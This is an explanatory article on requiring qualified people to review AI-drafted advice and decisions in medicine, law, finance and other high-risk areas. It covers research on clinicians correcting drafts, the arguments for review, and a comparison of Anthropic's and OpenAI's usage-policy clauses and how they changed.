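# Professional review of AI advice and decisions before they reach people, in health, law and finance

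## What review before delivery is and why it is required

Review before delivery is a safeguard in which a qualified person checks each piece of advice that an artificial intelligence (AI) system prepares for someone, or each decision it proposes about someone. The reviewer can change or stop the advice before it reaches that person, or the decision before it takes effect. Lawmakers, professional bodies and AI companies impose versions of this requirement, mainly in high-risk domains. These are fields, such as medicine, law and finance, where a wrong output can seriously harm a person's health, rights or livelihood.

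### A patient's question, from message to reply

An invented exchange between a patient and a clinic shows the parts of review before delivery, but the hazard in it, a methotrexate overdose, is real. People with rheumatoid arthritis, psoriasis or Crohn's disease take methotrexate once a week, although some cancer patients take it daily. In *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases* (2020), the UK medicines regulator counted 11 reports since 2006 of serious toxicity in people who had taken the weekly drug every day by mistake. Some overdoses have been fatal. The mistakes arose at every stage of care, including communication with patients.

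Suppose a woman with rheumatoid arthritis has just started a drug that she should take once a week, in a 15 mg dose. She uses her clinic's patient portal, a secure website for messages between patients and staff, to ask whether to take her tablets with food. The clinic's software passes her question and parts of her medical record to a language model. The model drafts a polite reply that answers her question but includes an instruction to take 15 mg each morning. A physician checks the draft against the prescription and sees the error. The physician changes "each morning" to "every Monday", adds a warning never to take the drug daily, and asks whether she has already taken more than one dose. The physician then sends the reply, so the patient sees only the corrected version.

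The AI provider is the company that supplies the model and sets the terms of its use. The deployer is the business or professional who uses the model to serve people or make decisions about them, in this case the clinic. There are often other firms between the two. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a Dutch academic hospital where clinicians tried out AI-drafted replies for 16 weeks in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the drafts, Microsoft's cloud service supplied the model, and Epic, a maker of electronic health records, built it into the record system. The hospital was still the deployer because its staff answered the patients.

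The model's text is a draft until someone approves it. The physician is the qualified reviewer, a person with the training or experience to judge the output in its field, and a licence where the law requires one. Pressing "send" is the release. The patient is the individual, the person who receives the advice or is the subject of the decision. The main alternative to this arrangement is sampling afterwards, in which the clinic would let the model answer patients directly and a physician would read a share of the replies at the end of the week. Sampling measures quality and finds faults, but too late to help a patient who has already taken the tablets.

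Hospitals now hold large records of clinicians' corrections to AI drafts. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) collected 146,681 patient messages from about three months at Stanford Health Care, each with the AI draft and the clinician's final reply. A physician who examined 100 of the drafts found errors in 57. That share probably overstates the general rate, because the researchers took half the sample from drafts that software had already flagged. Some drafts are faulty because they leave out a necessary question. In an example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug wrote about constant nausea, and the draft suggested that she might need to change her diet because of the medication. A physician replaced this with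 a question about whether she could be pregnant.

### Advice, decisions and general information

The arthritis patient received advice, which she could follow, query or ignore. A decision takes effect whether or not the person agrees, as when a lender refuses a loan, an insurer turns down a claim or an employer drops a candidate from a shortlist. The person affected often sees nothing the model wrote. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which sets the terms for using its Claude models, requires review of both advice and decisions. A physician checking advice asks whether it is right for the patient. A loan officer checking a proposed refusal must also ask whether the facts about the applicant are correct, which the applicant alone may be able to confirm.

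Individual advice is a recommendation applied to one person's circumstances. "Methotrexate for arthritis is normally a weekly drug" is general information that a clinic could print on a leaflet, while "Take 15 mg on Monday" is individual advice. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Google, defines individualized medical advice as either a diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms, history or test results, or a management plan tailored to the patient. Because a plan can include lifestyle changes as well as tests and referrals, this definition comes close to wellness advice. Wellness advice is general guidance on sleep, stress, nutrition or exercise that does not diagnose or treat a condition, and it usually needs no review.

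American lawyers draw a similar line. Anyone may explain what the law is, but only a licensed attorney may apply it to a particular person's situation. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) describes this rule and compares how successive models answered a worker who had shouted "I resign" at a manager, walked out, and wanted to know whether the job was gone. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, gave a disclaimer that it was not a lawyer and described what resigning usually implies. GPT-5.5 Pro, from 2026, answered on the assumption that the worker was in California and wrote that the employer might very likely treat the outburst as an immediate resignation. The newer answer is more useful because it addresses the worker's own situation, which also makes it much closer to legal advice.

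### The reasons for the rule

People who defend review before delivery give several reasons, often together. When Anthropic added safeguards for high-risk uses, it explained in *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) that some decisions "may have significant consequences for individuals and require specialized expertise". The consequences and the need for expertise are two separate reasons, and each alone would support a somewhat different rule.

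The oldest reason for requiring review is that recipients usually cannot tell good advice from bad. In *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), the US Supreme Court upheld the licensing of physicians, observing that anyone may need a doctor but "comparatively few can judge" a doctor's learning and skill, so patients must rely on the licence. Patients who consult a chatbot have the same difficulty. According to *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, lay users have no training in interpreting symptoms or weighing possible diagnoses, and so have few independent grounds for checking a recommendation. Escher and colleagues find a similar problem in law, where people without research skills often skip verification or ask a second chatbot.

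Experiments support this. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had four physicians grade 150 AI answers to real medical questions, and 44% fell into the low-accuracy group. In further studies, they showed 300 lay participants a mixture of doctors' answers, accurate AI answers and inaccurate AI answers. Participants guessed the source correctly about half the time, no better than chance, and were as confident when wrong as when right. They reported a strong tendency to follow the inaccurate AI answers, which they rated about as highly as the doctors'. In a study of legal advice, *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), participants who did not know the source were more willing to act on a model's advice than on lawyers'. The model's text was more complex, which readers may have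 taken for quality. Both studies used models that are now old. Better models give fewer bad answers, but lay readers still have no new way to recognise the bad ones.

The recipient's ignorance alone, however, does not justify a check on every output. In *Dent*, the Court defended a single test of the adviser before practice begins. Nobody reads each prescription a licensed doctor writes simply because the patient cannot assess it. The parallel for AI would be to examine and certify the system, as some scholars discussed by Escher and colleagues propose for legal chatbots.

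AI outputs need review before delivery, not just afterwards, when the harm they could cause is irreversible. A patient may die of a methotrexate overdose, and a migrant who misses a filing deadline on bad advice may face deportation with no way to reopen the matter. Harm can also stay hidden. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride from his diet, replaced table salt with sodium bromide, and ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His physicians learned of the chatbot only after days of treatment and never recovered the conversation. Someone whom a chatbot wrongly reassures may never realise that the conversation delayed their diagnosis. This is less of a problem in a clinic, which keeps its messages on file, but even a complete file cannot undo permanent harm.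 The argument justifies checking outputs beforehand if they can do lasting damage, but it does not settle whether a person or a program should check them.

Under licensing law, once a legislature has reserved an act to licence holders, one of them must perform or adopt it, even if a model would do it better. According to the summary of *Dent* in U.S. Reports, the official record of the Court's decisions, a state may set demanding qualifications for a profession if they suit the profession and a candidate can attain them by reasonable study. If licensing were the only ground for review, review would cover only reserved acts, such as a diagnosis or a legal opinion, and not a hiring decision, for which no one needs a licence. This ground can also be criticised for protecting the profession. Escher and colleagues, who favour enforcement, acknowledge that lawyers file complaints about unlicensed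 practice more often than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials report few serious consumer injuries in a given year.

A licence also makes a professional answerable for their advice. A lawyer owes the client competence, loyalty and confidentiality, can lose the right to practise, and is liable for malpractice. None of this applies when a nonlawyer gives the same advice, so an injured client has less recourse. DeVerna and colleagues find the same gap in medicine, where malpractice law determines who is responsible for a clinician's advice but has no equivalent for a chatbot's. A reviewer who takes responsibility for the AI's output closes this gap. DeVerna and colleagues propose another way to close it, by extending physicians' malpractice liability to chatbots that offer medical guidance. An injured patient would then have a claim even if no clinician had reviewed the advice.

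The remaining reason for review, which applies mainly to decisions, is that people need a decision-maker who can listen to them and change the result. Someone refused by a bank or benefits office may know that the income figure is out of date or that the missed payment was the bank's own mistake. European law recognises this need with a right "to obtain human intervention" in an automated decision, although Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* notes the lack of guidance on how to judge the quality of such a review. A reviewer who approves the refusal beforehand without contacting the applicant does nothing to meet this need, which a hearing after the refusal could meet completely.

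### Where the reasons come apart

These differences matter because policymakers rarely say what a person added to an automated process is there to do. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) report this in *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article that identifies nine possible reasons for adding one. They argue that unless policymakers state the person's role, nobody can assess whether adding the person has worked.

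A rule meant to catch errors needs an attentive expert with enough time, access to the underlying facts and the authority to change the output. Expertise affects which errors a reviewer finds. In the Stanford sample of 100 drafts, the physician marked 54 faults in clinical reasoning and the better of two automated checkers marked 36, but that checker marked twice as many communication faults as the physician did. The software was especially weak at detecting violations of local working procedures. Chen and colleagues attribute this weakness to knowledge that staff have and sometimes never write down.

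A rule meant only to make someone answerable is much easier to satisfy, because it needs only a named signatory, who need not have read closely. *Humans in the Loop* describes a cynical version of the accountability role, in which the person serves as a "liability sponge" who absorbs blame and shields the makers of the system. The article's examples come from outside AI advice. In one, the US Navy charged the captain of the destroyer USS John McCain with homicide after the ship's 2017 collision with another vessel killed ten sailors. The crew had been using a navigation display that showed who was steering, but the notice was too small for the helmsmen to register. The Navy then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

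Pharmacy Times' *Implement Strategies Now to Prevent Patient Death From Accidental Daily Methotrexate Dosing* describes a patient in a rehabilitation facility whose weekly methotrexate prescription was sent to the pharmacy as a daily one. According to the media reports it cites, the prescriber approved the order, and the dispensing system allowed the pharmacist to bypass a high-dose alert. The patient died, and both professionals faced manslaughter charges. Both were qualified and accountable, yet the wrong dose went out. No AI was involved, but reviewers of AI drafts can fail in the same way. In a simulation reported in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, at least 65% of participants missed each of four planted errors. This is a low detection rate, the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer notices and corrects or stops. One suspected cause is automation bias,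 the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it to be wrong.

The person or tool that catches an error need not be the one accountable for it. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) describes a study in African primary care in which an AI tool commented on clinicians' own assessments and the clinicians made the final decisions. They made minor changes in 24% of encounters and major ones in 13%, most often to the treatment plan. In one minor change, a two-year-old's dose of an allergy medicine was corrected to suit the child's age.

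### The older model: supervision of junior staff

Professionals were approving other people's work long before language models existed. Senior doctors oversee trainees, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and lawyers check the documents that paralegals prepare. Vedadi and colleagues modelled their system, a version of Google's diagnostic AI, AMIE, on medical supervision. It interviews the patient without giving individual advice, then writes up the case with a proposed diagnosis, a plan and a message for the patient. A primary care physician edits these and authorises their release, or arranges to speak to the patient directly, and remains accountable for the decision. The team tested the arrangement in 60 simulated scenarios with actors playing patients, so the results do not show how it would perform in an ordinary clinic.

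The supervision of nurse practitioners and physician assistants is a precedent for review before delivery, but Vedadi and colleagues found no standard protocol for it. Practice varies with the jurisdiction, the role and even personal preference. Many of these staff see patients on their own and have considerable autonomy, while the physician is ultimately responsible. In some settings a physician must co-sign certain items, such as prescriptions, diagnostic tests or specialist referrals. The AMIE team extended that stricter practice to all individual advice. Under review before delivery, the person supervising a model must therefore do more than many clinics require of the person supervising a nurse practitioner.

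There are reasons to review a language model's drafts more strictly than a nurse practitioner's work. A nurse practitioner can lose their licence and can say when they are unsure. A language model may present outdated guidance as confidently as settled knowledge, as DeVerna and colleagues warn, so a reviewer can learn little from a draft's tone about where to look. Supervisors also check a junior colleague's work less closely as that colleague builds up a record of sound work. A model's record is less dependable, because a company can change how the model answers every question at once. A physician who has spent months learning where its drafts tend to go wrong may have to start again after an update.

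## What AI companies require of those who use their models

Companies that supply language models write review rules into the terms their customers accept. These rules are part of a contract, so a clinic in a country with no AI statute must still follow them to keep its access to the model. Anthropic introduced a new version of its rules on 12 November 2026, and OpenAI introduced a much less detailed one on 20 November.

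### Anthropic's review clause

Anthropic requires review of what it calls High-risk AI Recommendations, which are advice to a person, or proposed decisions about one, in any of eleven listed areas. A qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before an individual receives the advice or anyone acts on the proposed decision. The requirement applies to everyone who uses Claude for such recommendations, including a two-person start-up that accesses it through a cloud company.

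Anthropic does not define "meaningfully". Comparing a methotrexate draft with the prescription clearly counts as review by a physician, while approving forty drafts in two minutes does not. The policy is little help in judging cases between these, because it sets no minimum review time, does not list the records a reviewer must see and does not cap workload. The requirement of authority is easier to apply. A call-centre worker who reads out a proposed refusal but cannot change it is not a reviewer, even if they read it carefully.

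Reviewers must have training or experience in the field, but they need a licence only where the law requires one for the underlying activity. An experienced recruiter can review a shortlist of candidates without a certificate, but a diagnosis must be reviewed by someone legally allowed to diagnose. The reviewer remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness of whatever is sent out, so a physician who approves a model's instruction to take a weekly drug every morning is responsible for that error.

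The deployer must also tell the individual clearly that AI helped to produce the advice or decision. This duty extends to people who never used the software, such as a job applicant whom it ranked low. Anthropic does not require the deployer to name Claude or the company, explain what part the model played, or offer an appeal.

Anthropic applies a different rule when Claude controls equipment that could injure someone. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and something other than the model must enforce limits on speed, force or dose, but nobody has to approve each movement. A drug dose could come under either rule. If Claude suggests the dose on a screen, a clinician must review it first, but if Claude adjusts a pump directly, the policy requires a stop control and a fixed dose limit. Anthropic does not say whether a clinician must also review the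 pump's dose beforehand.

### The eleven areas

The list is specific enough that a deployer can usually tell whether a product falls inside it.

| Area | Outputs that need review |
|---|---|
| Legal | Advice on a person's rights, obligations or liability, or on what to do in a specific matter; legal documents for them to sign or file |
| Medical | Diagnosis; starting, stopping or changing a treatment; interpreting a person's symptoms or test results, including in mental health |
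| Finance | Personal recommendations on specific investment products; advice on a person's own taxes; tax returns for them to sign or file |
| Credit | Approving, refusing or setting the terms of a loan; credit scores used for such decisions |
| Insurance | Underwriting, pricing, claim outcomes, coverage decisions and cancellations |
| Housing | Approving, refusing or ranking applications; ending a tenancy; starting an eviction or foreclosure |
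| Employment | Screening, ranking and hiring; promotion, pay, hours and shifts; evaluation and discipline |
| Education and credentials | Admissions; grading exams that decide admission, graduation or a licence, except multiple-choice tests; findings of misconduct |
| Healthcare access | Priority in triage or on a waiting list; eligibility for treatment or care |
| Public benefits and services | Eligibility, amounts, suspension and termination |
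| Legal status and adjudication | Outcomes of civil, administrative and arbitration cases; immigration, asylum and citizenship status |

The legal, medical and finance entries mainly concern advice, and the other eight concern decisions. Some entries are narrower than their names suggest. The finance entry covers a recommendation to buy a particular fund, but not advice to clear a credit card balance before saving. The employment entry is unusually broad, so a café whose software moves one waiter's shift needs a qualified reviewer, just as a bank does when it refuses a mortgage. The list omits decisions in criminal justice and law enforcement because Anthropic prohibits them even with a reviewer.

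### Outputs that need no review

Anthropic exempts wellness content from professional review, as well as general information that the model does not apply to someone's circumstances. It also exempts explanations of advice, a diagnosis or a decision that a qualified person has already given. A patient whose cardiologist has diagnosed an irregular heartbeat can ask a hospital's chatbot what the diagnosis means. If the chatbot then suggests a lower dose of a blood thinner, it has made a new recommendation, and a clinician must review it before the patient sees it.

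Internal drafting, research and summaries are exempt unless they are the recommendation that the individual finally receives. A lawyer can therefore use Claude for a research memo without having the memo separately reviewed. The exemption is harder to apply to a summary that shapes a decision. If a manager reads a model's one-paragraph summaries of 200 job applications, an applicant may lose the job because the model left out their best qualification, even though it ranked no one. Anthropic does not explain when summarising becomes screening.

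Deployers may also use the model to carry out a decision that a person has already made, or to apply a fixed rule where it "exercises no judgment about the individual". A program that compares an applicant's income with a set threshold qualifies, but one that decides whether irregular freelance earnings count as stable income does not. The exemption depends on whether the model uses discretion, not how severe the result is, so a fixed formula can refuse someone a home loan without triggering the clause. The last exemption covers business operations that do not involve advice or decisions about a specific individual.

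### Decisions in the individual's favour

Some recommendations within the eleven areas can take effect without review if they are "wholly favorable" to the individual and the law permits it. Anthropic lists four: paying an insurance claim, approving coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service or programme, and granting or continuing a public benefit or service. An insurer can let the model pay simple claims at once and send each proposed refusal to a claims handler. Claimants get their money sooner, and handlers can focus on cases where a mistake would hurt someone.

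A partial approval, a reduced amount or an approval with conditions does not qualify. Anthropic gives no reason, but there are good ones. An insurer that pays $3,000 on a $4,000 claim has refused $1,000, and the claimant has as much reason to want that refusal checked as someone who receives nothing. If partial approvals counted, a company could avoid review by approving one dollar of every claim. Conditions can also make an approval useless, as when an insurer agrees to surgery only at a hospital the patient cannot reach.

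The wording is unclear about how to treat a deductible, the part of a loss that the customer has agreed to bear. If the $4,000 claim falls under a policy with a $500 deductible, a payment of $3,500 is everything the customer is owed but less than the customer asked for. A cautious insurer would review that payment, and because deductibles are so common, this would make the waiver much less useful.

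Loans, jobs, tenancies and university places are not on the list of favourable decisions, so even an approval needs review. A loan puts the borrower in debt, at a rate the model may have set. Offering a job to one candidate usually means rejecting the others. Decisions on the list carry less of this risk, but a benefit paid by mistake can become a debt if the agency later reclaims it.

### How the clause changed from 2023 to 2026

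Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), effective 15 September, required review only from businesses that gave consumers legal, medical or financial advice. A qualified professional had to check "any content" these businesses provided to consumers before it went out, which, read literally, included general leaflets. Anthropic completely prohibited businesses from making automated decisions about credit, employment or housing.

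The version of 6 June 2024 replaced that ban with a requirement for professional review. Anthropic now listed seven high-risk areas, adding insurance, employment and housing, academic testing and admissions, and automatically published journalism. The change relaxed the rules for lenders and employers, who could now automate much of a decision if a professional checked it. The clause also became narrower within each area, covering only advice, recommendations and subjective decisions that directly affected individuals. Anthropic encouraged review of other content but did not require it.

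Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced that, from 15 September 2025, the requirements would be further limited to consumer-facing outputs and would not apply to dealings between businesses. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' terms, recorded the resulting phrase, "specific consumer-facing use cases". The phrase fitted advice better than decisions, which are often shown to a business instead of the person they affect. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, shows its output to the employer, so a vendor could argue that the output was not consumer-facing. However, the announcement named employment as an example of a high-risk use.

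The 2026 review clause is no longer limited to consumer-facing uses. The test is now whether the model advises or decides about a specific individual, no matter who sees the output or who bought the software. The rule now covers a CV-screening tool sold to employers, but still doesn't cover a tool that compares suppliers' quotes for a factory. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, describes most of the changes as clarifications, but some vendors that relied on the 2025 wording must now arrange for a reviewer.

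Journalism is also no longer on the high-risk list, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, published on the day the policy took effect. This fits the new test, since a news article does not normally contain advice or a decision about one person.

Two smaller edits concern the reviewer. The 2023 and 2024 texts called for a "qualified professional in that field", while the current one accepts a person with relevant training or experience. The earlier texts also made "your business" responsible for the accuracy of the information. The current one makes the qualified person responsible, so at least under Anthropic's terms, responsibility has moved from the employer to the nurse or loan officer who approves a draft.

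### OpenAI's two rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) treat advice and decisions separately. OpenAI forbids building or offering AI tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Customers also may not imply that the AI holds professional credentials. For decisions, OpenAI forbids the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These actions include decisions, transactions and submissions that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. Many of OpenAI's twelve example areas match Anthropic's, but they also include critical infrastructure, product safety components and national security.

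The advice rule does not specify when the professional must take part or what they must do. A lawyer who reads every letter before the client sees it is certainly involved. A lawyer who wrote the model's instructions, or who reads a hundred sent letters at the end of each month, is arguably involved too. Only the first of these lawyers reviews the advice before it reaches the client, but a company that relied on monthly sampling could still claim to comply.

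OpenAI's rule on actions requires human review, but it does not require the reviewer to have training, experience, a licence or the authority to change the result. The rule also does not state that the review must happen before the action, although that is the natural reading, since a system that has already refused a loan by itself has automated the refusal. Unlike Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's does not require the affected person to be told that AI played a part.

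The two companies also define advice differently. OpenAI's rule covers only advice that requires a licence, and licensing requirements vary from place to place. Where the law lets anyone prepare tax returns for a fee, a tax-return tool would fall outside OpenAI's rule. Under Anthropic's policy, it would still need a reviewer, but the reviewer would not have to be licensed.

### The false reports of late 2025

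An earlier version of OpenAI's advice rule was widely misunderstood. On 29 October 2025 the company merged its separate product policies into one. According to Techyes' *Chatgpt legal medical advice rumor*, the forbidden uses included giving tailored advice "that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was suitably involved. The betting platform Kalshi then posted that ChatGPT "will no longer provide health or legal advice", but later deleted the post.

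Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, replied that this was untrue and that the model's behaviour had not changed. Kalshi had misread a rule for customers as an announcement about how the model would behave. The rule was not new either. OpenAI's previous policy had restricted tailored legal, health and financial advice in similar terms, and a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) from 3 October already contained the ban on automating high-stakes decisions without human review. *Decoding the New OpenAI Policy*, a blog post by the software company remio, quoted Singhal's denial at length, but its full title still included the claim that ChatGPT "No Longer Gives Professional Advice".

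The mistake was understandable, because the 2025 rule did not mention tools or other people. Someone who read it literally could conclude that asking ChatGPT for legal advice about their own divorce broke the rules. The words "building or offering" and "others" in the current version rule out that reading. A real change, which attracted less notice, is that OpenAI used to ask for "review" by a professional but since October 2025 has asked only for "appropriate involvement", a weaker demand.

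### Four cases under both policies

A website might ask tenants about their dispute and use a model to write a letter to the landlord. If the letter states that this tenant may withhold rent because of a broken boiler, the service is giving legal advice under Anthropic's policy. A qualified person must read the letter before the tenant gets it, and must be a lawyer if local law reserves such work to lawyers. A polite request for repairs is harder to classify because Anthropic does not define "legal documents". A standard form into which the software copies names and dates would be exempt because the software is following a fixed rule.

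Under OpenAI's policy, the same service needs a licensed professional's "appropriate involvement" if the advice requires a licence, and a lawyer might meet this requirement just by approving the templates. If the service also files papers with a court by itself, the filing is a submission that a human must review, but OpenAI does not specify who. The tenant could be the one who looks the papers over and presses "send", but a tenant who needs the service probably can't judge a court filing.

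When a bank uses Claude to assess a loan applicant and Claude proposes a refusal, Anthropic's terms require someone competent in lending to review the proposal, with the power to reverse it. The bank must also tell the applicant that it used AI. The same requirements apply if the model produces only a score, because Anthropic's credit entry includes scores used for lending decisions. If a loan officer has already refused the application and the model only writes the letter, the terms require no further review.

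OpenAI also requires human review of the proposed refusal, because credit is one of its sensitive areas. But the reviewer could be a temporary clerk who knows nothing about lending, and the applicant might never learn that a model was involved. OpenAI makes no exception for fixed rules, so its policy could cover a refusal made by applying a fixed rule, which Anthropic's does not cover.

Where the law permits, Anthropic lets an insurer use its model to approve a claim and pay it in full without a human reviewer. The insurer should probably still disclose the use of AI, because the waiver mentions only human review. But Anthropic adds that "legal obligations such as disclosure may still apply", which could refer to its own disclosure rule or only to statutes.

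OpenAI does not exempt decisions in a person's favor. Its list of high-stakes areas includes insurance, and paying a claim is a transaction that may materially affect the claimant. Read literally, OpenAI's rule is stricter here than Anthropic's, because a claimant would have to wait for a human to approve a payment that nobody disputes. An insurer could argue that paying a small claim in full is not "high-stakes", a term OpenAI explains only by listing effects and areas.

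If someone types that their left hand has been numb for three days and asks what is wrong, OpenAI's current rule does not apply, because the person is not offering a tool to others. If a clinic put the same model on its website to answer such questions, the clinic would need to involve a licensed professional.

Anthropic's policy is less clear. It applies to individuals as well as businesses, and the company's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make it part of the contract with each Claude.ai user. Its list of medical uses that need review includes interpreting an individual's symptoms to give a diagnosis, and the exemptions do not include personal use. Taken literally, the policy would require people who ask about their own symptoms to have a clinician read Claude's answer before they do, which is absurd. A better reading is that the duty covers only advice supplied to another person, as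 the phrase "provide a recommendation" suggests. The 2023 and 2024 versions avoided the problem by addressing the review duty to businesses. Anthropic created the problem when it extended the duty to anyone, and could remove it by adding personal use to the exemptions.

### Why the companies' own chatbots answer directly

OpenAI's usage policies bind its customers but not OpenAI itself. A clinic that offers a symptom chatbot must involve a professional, while OpenAI offers ChatGPT to the public without a clinician reading its answers first. OpenAI says that ChatGPT supplies information and does not replace a professional. In the reply that remio quotes, Singhal called it "a great resource to help people understand legal and health information".

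That explanation is weaker than it was when chatbots gave vague answers. Recent models' replies take account of a worker's state, employer and exact words, which in effect makes them individual advice. A better defence is that people who consult a chatbot for themselves know what they are using and have chosen to use it, whereas a clinic's patient may assume that the clinic takes responsibility for the answer. This difference justifies disclosure, and perhaps stricter duties for businesses. The oldest reason for review still applies in both cases, because someone using ChatGPT at home is no better than a clinic's patient at telling good advice from bad.

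Sceptics suspect that the companies restrict professional advice in their terms but still want their models to give it. FindLaw, a legal information site, described the October 2025 update as allowing "a figurative nudge and a wink" in ChatGPT's responses. A harsher criticism is that the terms exist to shift liability from the AI provider to its customers. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) lend this some support. OpenAI states there that customers should not expect to diagnose or treat "any health condition" with its services, yet it also sets terms for a product named ChatGPT for Healthcare. Clinicians who use that product must verify its information and must not rely mainly on it for decisions about a patient. OpenAI likewise describes its financial products as informational only and leaves users responsible for their decisions.

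Anthropic's decision to make the reviewer personally responsible supports the same conclusion. If a harmful answer reaches a patient, the provider can reply that its customer either skipped the review or employed someone who did it badly. The reviewer's role is close to that of the "liability sponge" that Crootof, Kaminski and Price warned about, except that the provider assigns the role in advance and pays nothing towards it.

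The criticism is weaker than it may seem. A patient injured by a clinic's chatbot has usually never agreed to the provider's terms, so those terms alone cannot decide whether the patient may sue the provider. It also makes sense to put the duty on the deployer, because it holds the medical record and employs the physicians. Lawmakers have been moving in a similar direction. The law firm Baker Donelson found in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that the two companies' late-2025 policies aligned closely with new state restrictions on AI therapy. And a reviewer who catches an overdose protects the patient whatever the provider's motive for requiring review. Suspicion about that motive becomes more serious if the provider makes no effort to check that the review happens.

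### Enforcement

Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors use of its models. If the team suspects a violation, it can warn the customer or slow, limit or cut off their access. OpenAI also monitors use and can withdraw access, and customers can appeal if they think it has made a mistake. Neither company's policy requires deployers to keep a record of their reviews or to prove that a qualified person did them.

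A missing review is hard for the provider to detect. The provider's systems process the question and the model's draft, but the physician usually corrects the draft afterwards in the clinic's own software. The provider may therefore receive identical traffic from a clinic that checks every reply and one that checks none. A bot network or a request for malware leaves more evidence in the conversation itself. Anthropic named influence operations, weapons development and surveillance when it described the misuse that informed its 2026 revision.

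OpenAI used to review customers' products before launch. The history in its usage policies mentions an "App Review" process in March 2022. That October, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval after submitting an application, and in November it dropped the registration requirement and moved to a mix of automated and manual monitoring for violations after launch. However, it now expects customers to have a human review high-stakes actions.

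Anthropic and OpenAI can also vary their rules by private agreement. Anthropic may tailor its use restrictions in contracts with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate, and OpenAI grants selected partners exceptions case by case. Someone whose benefits claim goes through a government system built on one of these models therefore cannot tell from the public policy alone whether the agency has to follow the published review rule.

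## Where wellness advice ends and healthcare begins

A language model can suggest a regular bedtime or a brisk walk after lunch without anyone reviewing the answer first. Anthropic exempts wellness content from its review clause. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) leaves low-risk wellness products out of its medical device rules, and Illinois exempts self-help materials from its law on AI therapy. Each has to decide what counts as wellness, and the same product can be exempt under one rule but covered by another.

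### Why wellness advice is usually exempt

The exemption exists mainly because wellness advice seldom does serious harm. If a model wrongly tells a healthy office worker that afternoon naps will not affect their sleep, the worker loses a few hours' rest and can stop napping. The worker can also judge the advice by trying it, which a patient cannot safely do with a dose of methotrexate. Irreversible harm and the recipient's inability to judge the advice are therefore weaker reasons for review here, although they still matter for someone with an undiagnosed heart condition who takes up sprinting.

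People do not usually need a licence to give wellness advice. Personal trainers, sports coaches and magazine columnists tell people how to eat and exercise, although some US states reserve individual nutrition counselling for licensed dietitians. If a clinician had to approve every stretching routine a gym's app suggested, the app would face a stricter rule than the gym's trainers.

There is also too much wellness advice for any profession to check. Suppose a fitness app answers a million questions a day and a reviewer needs two minutes for each answer. The company would need more than 4,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day, and they would spend most of their time approving basic advice, such as to drink water and warm up.

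### Three ways of drawing the line

In its 2024 policy, Anthropic did not count "wellness advice" as healthcare. Since November 2026, it has instead exempted "wellness content, such as education on sleep, stress, nutrition, or exercise". Advice tells a person what to do, whereas education can be the same for every reader. A cautious deployer might therefore conclude that a personalised plan, such as a twelve-week running schedule based on a user's age and weight, is no longer exempt.

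That is probably a misreading, because "such as" makes education only an example. The neighbouring exemption for general information applies only if the model does not relate the information to the individual's circumstances, and Anthropic attached no such condition to wellness content. In any case, a running schedule for a healthy adult no longer needs an exemption, because the medical entry now lists specific acts, such as diagnosis, and the schedule involves none of them. A nutrition app had more need of an express exemption in 2024, when the healthcare entry covered anything "affecting healthcare decisions".

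The 2026 wording narrows the exemption for advice to people who are ill. Under the 2024 text, a company could argue that a diet for a kidney patient was nutrition advice and therefore exempt. The 2026 exemptions cover only work that does not itself provide a high-risk recommendation, so a diet meant to treat kidney disease needs review even if the app calls it nutrition. Anthropic's ban on promoting eating disorders applies to every use, including wellness.

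Whether the FDA regulates a wellness product as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends and claims. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued on 6 January to replace a 2019 version, says the agency does not intend to regulate products that are intended only for general wellness and pose a low risk to safety. An app's maker can claim that it helps users manage stress, sleep better or lose weight. The maker can also mention a chronic disease if experts generally accept that healthy habits matter to it, but can claim only that the habit "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it. The maker of software that tracks sleep and exercise may therefore claim that it helps someone live well with anxiety, but not that it treats an anxiety disorder.

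To decide whether a product is low risk under this guidance, the FDA asks whether it pierces the skin, sits inside the body or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could injure someone. A glucose sensor with microneedles is not low risk, even if its maker sells it only to people without diabetes. But the FDA does not ask what happens if the product's advice is wrong. It counts as low risk, for example, software that records what people eat and alerts them, a relative or a healthcare provider to "unhealthy dietary activity". Those alerts could be dangerous for a user with anorexia, even though the technology for recording food is harmless.

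The guidance is not binding, and the FDA warns that a product's inclusion in it does not show that the product is safe or effective. An app outside the wellness category may need the agency's authorisation before sale, but the guidance does not require a clinician to check what the app tells each user.

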